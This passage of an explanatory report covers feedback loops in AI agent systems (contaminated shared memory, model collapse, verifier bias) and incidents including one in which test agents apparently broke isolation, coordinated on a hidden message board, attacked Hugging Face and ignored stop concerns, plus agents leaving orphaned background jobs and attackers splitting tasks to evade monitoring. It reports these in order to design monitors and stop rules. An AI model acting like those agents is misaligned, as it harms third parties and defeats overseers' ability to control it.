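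A few early answers usually determined whether a run locked in to mostly true or mostly false records. Of 220 runs with five models, 173 ended with more than half of the records false, often nearly all of them, while 39 ended with less than a third false and eight finished in between. In two runs with Google's Gemma 3 27B, the first eight records contained the same mix, seven false and one true. In one run the agent answered correctly at first, and 7 per cent of the final records were false. In the other it repeated the false figure, and 99 per cent were false.

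Even when only one of the ten initial records was wrong, the memory ended up mostly false in half of 20 runs with one of the models.

The invented company is a worst case, because no model could know the right figure. The researchers also ran the test with capital cities. When every retrieved record was false, the models repeated the false answer 71 per cent of the time for the capitals they knew least well and 41 per cent of the time for those they knew best. A company's monthly sales are probably closer to the invented case.

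The search method also matters. Most real systems retrieve the records most similar to the question, and this tended to preserve whatever the memory began with. Here it meant retrieving the same eight records at almost every step. When one record in ten was false at the start, similarity search cut the share of runs that ended mostly false from 53 to 3 per cent. When nine in ten were false, it raised the share from about 90 to 100 per cent.

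### Correcting a memory early

Chen and colleagues also varied when the agent received 15 verified answers. The share of runs that ended mostly false was 20 per cent when all 15 came first, 33 per cent when they were evenly spaced, 40 per cent when they came last and 47 per cent when the agent received none. Each percentage comes from only 15 runs, but the order was the same in a larger test with 220 runs per schedule.

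Simple arithmetic explains much of this. Adding 15 true records to the original ten lowers the false share from 90 to 36 per cent. If the agent has already added 135 false answers, the same 15 true records lower the false share only from 99 to 90 per cent.

Two plausible safeguards did badly. One admitted a new record only if it agreed with most existing records. When most records were false, it rejected corrections and brought the share of false records to 99 per cent with every model. The other labelled each record with its source, which helped only when the label was related to whether the record was true.

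Checking claims before storing them can work if the check tests support for the claim itself. *ConsistencyGate* (2026) has a model score the support for each candidate fact several times and rejects facts with a low average score. This consistently reduced contamination across three benchmarks and four models, but it also rejected some true facts, mainly ones that the source only implied.

### Summaries that recreate their own mistakes

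Agents often store lessons from earlier tasks as well as facts. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) raises the concern that a wrong lesson can return after it is deleted. An agent follows the lesson, a log records what it did, and the agent later derives the same wrong lesson from the log.

The researchers compared four kinds of memory, using three models on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated environments. After ten rounds of learning, average success on new tasks was:

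| What the agent keeps | Success |
|---|---|
| Records of past attempts | 53.5% |
| Lessons drawn from them | 49.0% |
| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary lessons written for each task when useful | 59.9% |

In a more direct test, agents wrote lessons in both versions, but discarded them after the task in one and stored them in the other. Discarding the lessons raised the success rate in all four comparisons, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. The design with temporary lessons also used the fewest model calls on average.

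These results show that stored lessons can do harm, but they don't prove that recreated errors caused the harm. Wang and colleagues found only associations between old and new faulty lessons. Raw records can also carry mistakes forward, since they include actions the agent took on bad advice.

### Model collapse

Training on model output creates a slower feedback loop, in which old output changes the model itself. Model collapse is the progressive loss of quality when models train on the output of earlier models. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguish early collapse, when a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, when its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

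Rare cases can disappear through sampling alone. Suppose one report in 1,000 mentions a product recall, and each new model trains on 1,000 reports by its predecessor. Even if the predecessor has learned that frequency perfectly, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of its 1,000 reports mentions a recall. A model trained only on those reports cannot recover the topic.

Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, then trained each new generation on text from the one before. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well. The first model scored 34, and later generations scored 20 to 28 points higher. Performance declined only slightly when each generation also trained on a random 10 per cent of the original data.

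### Replacing data or adding to it

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) objected that earlier studies had mostly discarded the old data at each generation, whereas data on the internet accumulate. The researchers trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. Error rose when each model's stories replaced the previous data, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added them to all the earlier data. With models that generate faces, error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old.

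Linear regression shows why. The first model estimates d coefficients from T examples whose labels contain random noise of variance σ². Its expected error is

E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The model then labels the same T inputs, with fresh noise of the same size added to the labels, and the next model learns from them. If the new labels replace the old ones, each generation keeps all the earlier noise and adds its own. The variances add, so the error after n generations is nE₁.

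If the data accumulate, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the training set when it arrives. Its noise therefore shifts the estimate by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The total is

E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

which always stays below E₁ × π²/6, or about 1.64E₁.

A third option is to discard the old data but generate a larger synthetic set each time, to match the size of the accumulated one. The error then grows slowly but without limit, as 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n.

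| Generations | Replace | Replace with a growing set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

*Error as a multiple of E₁*

Adding more synthetic data is therefore a poor substitute for keeping the originals. But the memory that Chen and colleagues studied also kept everything, and it still filled with errors. The regression result assumes that each generation adds independent noise, whereas an agent that copies a false record repeats the same error. Keeping the original evidence protects a shared memory only if agents can find that evidence among the copies.

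When several models train on each other's output, stability also depends on which models learn from which. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, prove that a model collapses if it learns, directly or indirectly, from a model that keeps retraining without any path back to a stable source, such as human data or a model that no longer changes. A collapsed model in this sense has much larger error than the same amount of natural data would give, but it may still be useful. In one of their examples, a model collapses even though it learns from a stable source, because it also learns from a second model that trains only on its own output.

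Total collapse may be remote in practice. *Position* (2025) calculates that in a simple sampling model, the expected number of generations before only one outcome is left is proportional to the size of the dataset. Rare outcomes can disappear much sooner.

### How good a verifier must be

Filtering is the other main defence. In Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, a generator labels examples, gets a share p of them wrong, and a verifier decides which ones to keep. Let φ be the chance that it keeps a right label and ψ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Right labels are in the majority after filtering if (1 − p)φ is greater than pψ, which means that p must be below

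p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

In the idealised case of two classes and unlimited data, the next model is perfect if the generator's error rate is below a threshold, p*, and always wrong if it is above it. With no filter, p* is 0.5. A verifier that keeps 90 per cent of right labels and 30 per cent of wrong ones raises p* to 0.75, so the next model would still be perfect if the generator were wrong 70 per cent of the time.

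Real tasks have no such sharp threshold. Feng and colleagues trained a model to calculate eigenvalues, and it got about 20 per cent of cases right within a 1 per cent tolerance. A new model trained on 10 million of its unfiltered answers did worse than the original, while perfect filtering nearly doubled accuracy. Filtered data began to beat the original model at a p* of about 0.65, equivalent to a verifier that keeps every right answer and about half of the wrong ones. Because 0.65 is below the original model's error rate of 0.8, p* is more useful for ranking verifiers than for setting a minimum standard.

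A stronger model can be a worse verifier. Llama-3 wrote better news summaries than Llama-2, but when it selected from Llama-2's summaries, the result was about as good as random selection. Llama-2's own selection worked better, perhaps because it favoured examples that were easy to learn.

### Learning the verifier's bias

Each round of filtering and retraining also moves the model towards the verifier's judgements, so if the verifier is slightly wrong, the model ends up wrong in the same way. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses this effect with linear regression.

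Suppose the true value is 10, the verifier's belief is centred on 11, and each round halves the model's distance from 11. A model that starts at 14 moves to 12.5, then 11.75, and converges to 11, so its error falls from 4 towards 1. A model that starts at 10.4 moves to 10.7, then 10.85, and also converges to 11, so its error rises from 0.4 towards 1. A stricter verifier with the same belief speeds up the convergence but doesn't change the value the model converges to. The loop is stable, and its final accuracy depends on how close the verifier's belief is to the true value.

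Yi and colleagues also tested a generator of handwritten digits that had learned from only 500 real images. After 40 rounds of filtering by a verifier trained on 60,000 real images, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, where lower is better. A generator trained directly on the 60,000 images scored 17.6. Unfiltered retraining made the digits much worse, and with weaker verifiers, quality plateaued early or declined. The gains thus came largely from the real data used to train the verifier.

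The regression proof assumes a fixed filtering threshold and a convenient arrangement of inputs. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) relaxes these assumptions. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) adds that a verifier with narrow experience can speed up collapse by removing variety from the data. For example, a verifier that has seen only reports on large markets might reject accurate reports on small ones, and the next writer would produce fewer of them.

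### What to store and when to test it again

A record of where a claim came from should point to evidence a reader can check, such as "sales figure from the chart on page 12, which the reviewer opened on 3 November", rather than just name a source, such as "written by the report team". *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory service, MemClaw, that tracks each entry's origin, which version is current, who may read it and how it moves between agents.

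Original evidence should be stored separately from the team's reports and summaries. The searcher can still use old reports to find leads, but the reviewer should follow each citation back to something the team did not write. Following that rule in November would have exposed the claim about the rival's prices. Summaries can either be temporary, as in the best design Wang and colleagues tested, or link to the passages they summarise.

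Designers should test claims before agents start to reuse them, when a correction has the most effect, and afterwards test the most frequently retrieved claims most often. Each test should check the claim against its original source, not against other stored entries. If a claim fails, designers should mark it as superseded and use the recorded origins to find the reports and lessons that depend on it. Some entries are better deleted. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), selectively adding and deleting entries improved the performance of three agents by an average of 10 percentage points over simpler policies.

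For training, a designer can keep the original data in every round and measure φ and ψ on a hand-labelled sample of the current model's output. The decision to continue should depend on a separate set of human-checked cases that the verifier did not help choose. The verifier's approval rate is a poor guide because it can keep rising while the model learns the verifier's mistakes.

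## Learning from incidents and setting stop rules

Experiments usually change one link or one design at a time, while live incidents show how all the links in a system act together. For each incident, a designer can ask which links made the problem grow, which held it back and what ended it.

### Five seconds in 2010

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. Its selling program targeted 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes this account from the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, written jointly by staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

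The program's rule created a reinforcing loop, because heavier trading made it sell more and its own sales added to the trading. If nobody else had reacted, every 100 contracts it sold would have led to only nine more sales in the next minute, a gain of 0.09. The gain would exceed 1 only if each contract the program sold led to more than 11 contracts of trading. Other traders did react, and volume per minute rose to nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, high-frequency traders deepened the fall by taking the last few contracts at the best price before slower traders could.

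Buyers who step in when prices fall normally limit a decline, but by 2:45:28 almost none were left. The remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day, and the price had fallen 5.1 per cent in 13 minutes. The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed, and by 3:08 they were nearly back to where they had started.

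The timing suggests that the pause helped, although there was no comparable market without a pause to check this against. The pause covered only the E-mini, and some shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades were made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but could be too short if major news moved the market.

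### Agents that found each other

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of very difficult hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through a shared software service, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95 per cent ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The main sources are OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, an AI evaluation organisation, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research.

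Agents on the message board reinforced each other's behaviour. On 11 July, after one agent showed that an early step of the attack worked, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because it had doubts, but when a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, it treated the message as authorisation and carried on.

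It is harder to say how much of the attack came from this influence. Wijk and colleagues used the model GPT-5.6 Sol to tag the stated motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It tagged 97 as seeking information about how the test was scored, 25 as having an assignment from another agent and 21 as trying to help their peers. An agent could have several motives. The investigators had no time to check the tags carefully, and GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the incident.

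The agents may also have been misbehaving before they met. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. It is therefore unclear how strongly the misbehaviour spread between agents. OpenAI's figures support this caution, since 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198, out of 898, that none of its models had ever solved. The agents on the board ran on similar models and faced the same obstacle, so some would probably have acted alike without any contact.

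The board also helped a false consensus persist. Its agents had read that the scoring program would reject answers obtained by an unintended route, and they spent days trying to get around this. OpenAI's version had no such check, so many of them already had answers that would have earned full marks. The mistake was hard to correct because an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it normally could not tell the others what had happened.

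The agents did sometimes check one another. One agent suggested emailing the owner of a dataset and asked its peers to approve or veto the idea. A peer vetoed it, and the agent dropped it. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan, heard nothing and went ahead. A few agents refused to take part, but Wijk and colleagues found that ethical doubts rarely changed what agents did. Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

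### A reset that did not last

OpenAI had already removed an earlier message board without realising how important it was. On 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents made the shared service fail. The security team closed one route the agents had used and rebuilt the service, which also erased the messages. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the end of the next day the agents had a new board. In late May, an internal team had noticed agents leaving messages, but the people leading the July response did not know what this meant. Much like the bookseller's manual price cut in 2011, the reset cleared what had built up but did not change the conditions that had produced it.

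The attack on Hugging Face ended in stages. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process ended their runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July, but agents kept breaking into OpenAI's own systems until 19 July, when a security alert prompted staff to begin stopping the tests.

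OpenAI monitors its models' written reasoning in many settings, but those monitors did not run on these tests. Anderson says OpenAI had intentionally switched monitoring off and was using models with reduced refusals for hacking requests. According to OpenAI, its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be too favorable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring with hindsight. In later tests, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often agents with ordinary safeguards would do the same.

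### A manager who approved too much

Anthropic's *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025) describes a less dramatic failure. An AI agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and gave customers too many discounts, so Anthropic added a manager agent, Seymour Cash, to restrain it. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and Claudius gave away half as many items. But the manager approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so some of the losses just shifted to those categories.

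Anthropic suspected that the shop had started making money despite its manager. The manager and Claudius ran on the same model, and they sometimes spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence", much like the copies of Claude in Anthropic's open-ended conversations. Making Claudius follow fixed procedures, such as looking up costs and delivery times before quoting a price, helped more than the manager did.

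### Loops in a live laboratory

For *Agents of Chaos*, twenty researchers spent two weeks in February 2026 trying to make agents fail. The agents had email accounts, a shared chat and permission to run programs. In one test, two agents had to reply to each other's messages with a thought and a further question. This loop lasted at least nine days according to one published version of the study, but about an hour according to the version on the project's website, which links to the raw logs. The agents then stopped the scheduled jobs that had kept the exchange going.

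A loop can also form inside one agent. An agent called Flux mistook its own chat messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code to compare with the supposed copy's. Another agent, Ash, correctly worked out what was happening but did not intervene, so its diagnosis did not stop the loop. Flux resolved the confusion by itself after about six minutes.

The study also includes a false alarm. Before the planned test, the agents' owner saw two of them replying to each other repeatedly, panicked and shut one down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages. The mistake affected only one experimental agent, but in a busy deployment, similar mistakes could make staff reluctant to use the stop button.

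When a researcher asked Ash to keep checking a file, Ash started two background programs with no end condition and reported that the setup was complete. If someone had stopped Ash, the programs could have kept running. Reid and colleagues list a similar failure among agents, which they call orphaned instances. Someone stops a supervising agent, but the agents to which it delegated work keep running.

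### Why incidents cannot give rates

These cases show that certain failures can happen, but not how often they happen or whether reinforcing links make them more common. *Agents of Chaos* looked for vulnerabilities and did not try to estimate failure rates. In the Hugging Face incident, the figure of over 90 per cent covers only agents on the message board. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched never used the board, and they are not a fair comparison group because the agents that found it were usually stuck on impossible tasks. A fair test would take equally stuck agents and randomly keep some of them off the board.

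Failures that a check prevents rarely become public. Suppose 10 per cent of unchecked deployments have a public failure each year, and a checking stage prevents nine in ten of those failures. If there are 100 unchecked deployments and 1,000 checked ones, each group has 10 public failures a year. Anyone counting news reports would conclude that checking makes no difference, although an unchecked deployment is ten times as likely to have a public failure.

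An organisation can better estimate how often things go wrong if it logs blocked errors and halted runs as well as failures. It also needs to count the runs that had no problems. To estimate the effect of a particular link between systems, it can repeat the same tasks in a test copy of the deployment with that link removed.

### Three quantities to watch

A monitor should cover the whole deployment, because agents that look normal individually can do harm together. Anderson cites a hacking group that got past monitoring by splitting an espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks for separate Claude agents.

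| Quantity | How to measure it | Reason to halt |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement without new evidence | For each important claim, count the agents that repeat it and the original sources behind it | The number of agents rises but the number of sources does not |
| Repeated states | Compare drafts, files and open objections with those of earlier rounds | The work returns to a state it has already left, or the same objection keeps coming back |
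| Message volume | Count messages per hour across all agents and channels | Traffic exceeds its normal range, or agents that should be isolated exchange any messages |

The simulated searches by Farr and colleagues showed that agreement alone is not a useful warning sign. In the AI Village's search for a nonexistent contact list, the warning sign was that each agent that came to believe in the list relied on the same empty file. A label giving the file's creator and evidence, as Reid and colleagues recommend, would have made this shared source easy to recognise.

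In the Hugging Face incident, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages on the main board in the first three hours. A stop rule based on unusually heavy traffic might have taken an hour or two to trigger. The agents were supposed to be isolated, so the first message was enough reason to halt.

Where agents are allowed to communicate, the designer can use rehearsals to set limits. Suppose the message limit is the highest count seen in 20 normal runs. If conditions stay the same, the next normal run has a 1 in 21 chance of exceeding it. Three limits set this way would wrongly halt up to one normal run in seven. With 99 rehearsals, that would fall to about 3 per cent. A designer who can't run that many rehearsals could let a first breach trigger a quick review and halt the run only at a higher limit.

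### What a halt has to stop

A short pause helps a market because new buyers can arrive while trading is stopped. An agent that resumes with the same messages in its context will probably continue as before, so something has to change during the pause. For example, a person might remove the false claim or close the channel that spread it. Reid and colleagues recommend saving checkpoints during long tasks so that staff can return the agents to an earlier, working state. Staff need to restore the shared files too, or the agents may pick up the same false claim again.

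A halt should stop the agents along with their scheduled jobs, background programs and helper agents, and withdraw their access to email, payments and other outside systems. Reid and colleagues warn that withdrawing a permission must interrupt work already under way, because some systems check permissions only when a task begins.

A halt for the report-writing team could first freeze delivery, so that no customer receives a doubtful report, and then stop the three agents and anything they started. It would leave the team's logs and drafts in place, because deleting them might clear the fault temporarily but would make its cause harder to find.

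### Who may stop a run and who may restart it

Stopping should be easier than restarting. Any staff member or the monitoring program could be allowed to halt the market-report team, but only a named person could restart it, after recording what went wrong and what has changed. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Hugging Face says in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that serious alerts now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

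The 30-minute rule sensibly makes stopping the default when the facts are unclear, but fast agents can do a lot in half an hour. The agents in the Hugging Face incident sent over 70,000 messages and files in about five days, or nearly 300 every half hour on average. An automatic pause could come first, leaving the 30 minutes to decide whether to resume. OpenAI says it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

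Stop and restart orders also need a channel that the agents cannot write to. On the message board, any agent could post "GO", and one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing their messages cryptographically, but at least one trusted a signature without checking it. Even a verified signature proves only who sent an order, and the sender may not have the authority to give it.

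Authority is simplest when one organisation controls every agent. Reid and colleagues call this singular governance and distinguish it from federated governance and open environments. In a federated system, several organisations share a service under agreed rules, and they can decide in advance who may suspend it. In an open environment, nobody is in charge, so a company can stop its own agents and cut its own connections, but outside agents will carry on. For example, Hugging Face could lock the attackers out of its systems, but only OpenAI could stop the tests that were running them.

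### Rehearsing the stop

A stop rule needs a test before launch, like any other part of the deployment. In a test copy, the designer can trigger each limit on purpose:

- Plant an unsupported claim in the shared files and see whether the monitor notices that agents are repeating it without new sources.
- Use the same contradictory requirements that test a revision limit, and see whether the monitor also detects the repeated drafts.
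- Have an agent start a background job, halt the deployment, and check an hour later whether anything is still writing files, sending messages or spending money.
- Restart with the original fault still present and see whether the monitor catches it again.

The rehearsal should last about as long as the real task and include a halt at night or on a weekend, to find out whether the person responsible answers. Staff should also rehearse false alarms, so they learn to confirm that an alarm is false and resume work without switching off the monitor.

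The test copy needs its own monitoring, spending limits and barriers to outside systems. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that ran without the safeguards OpenAI used for its public products.
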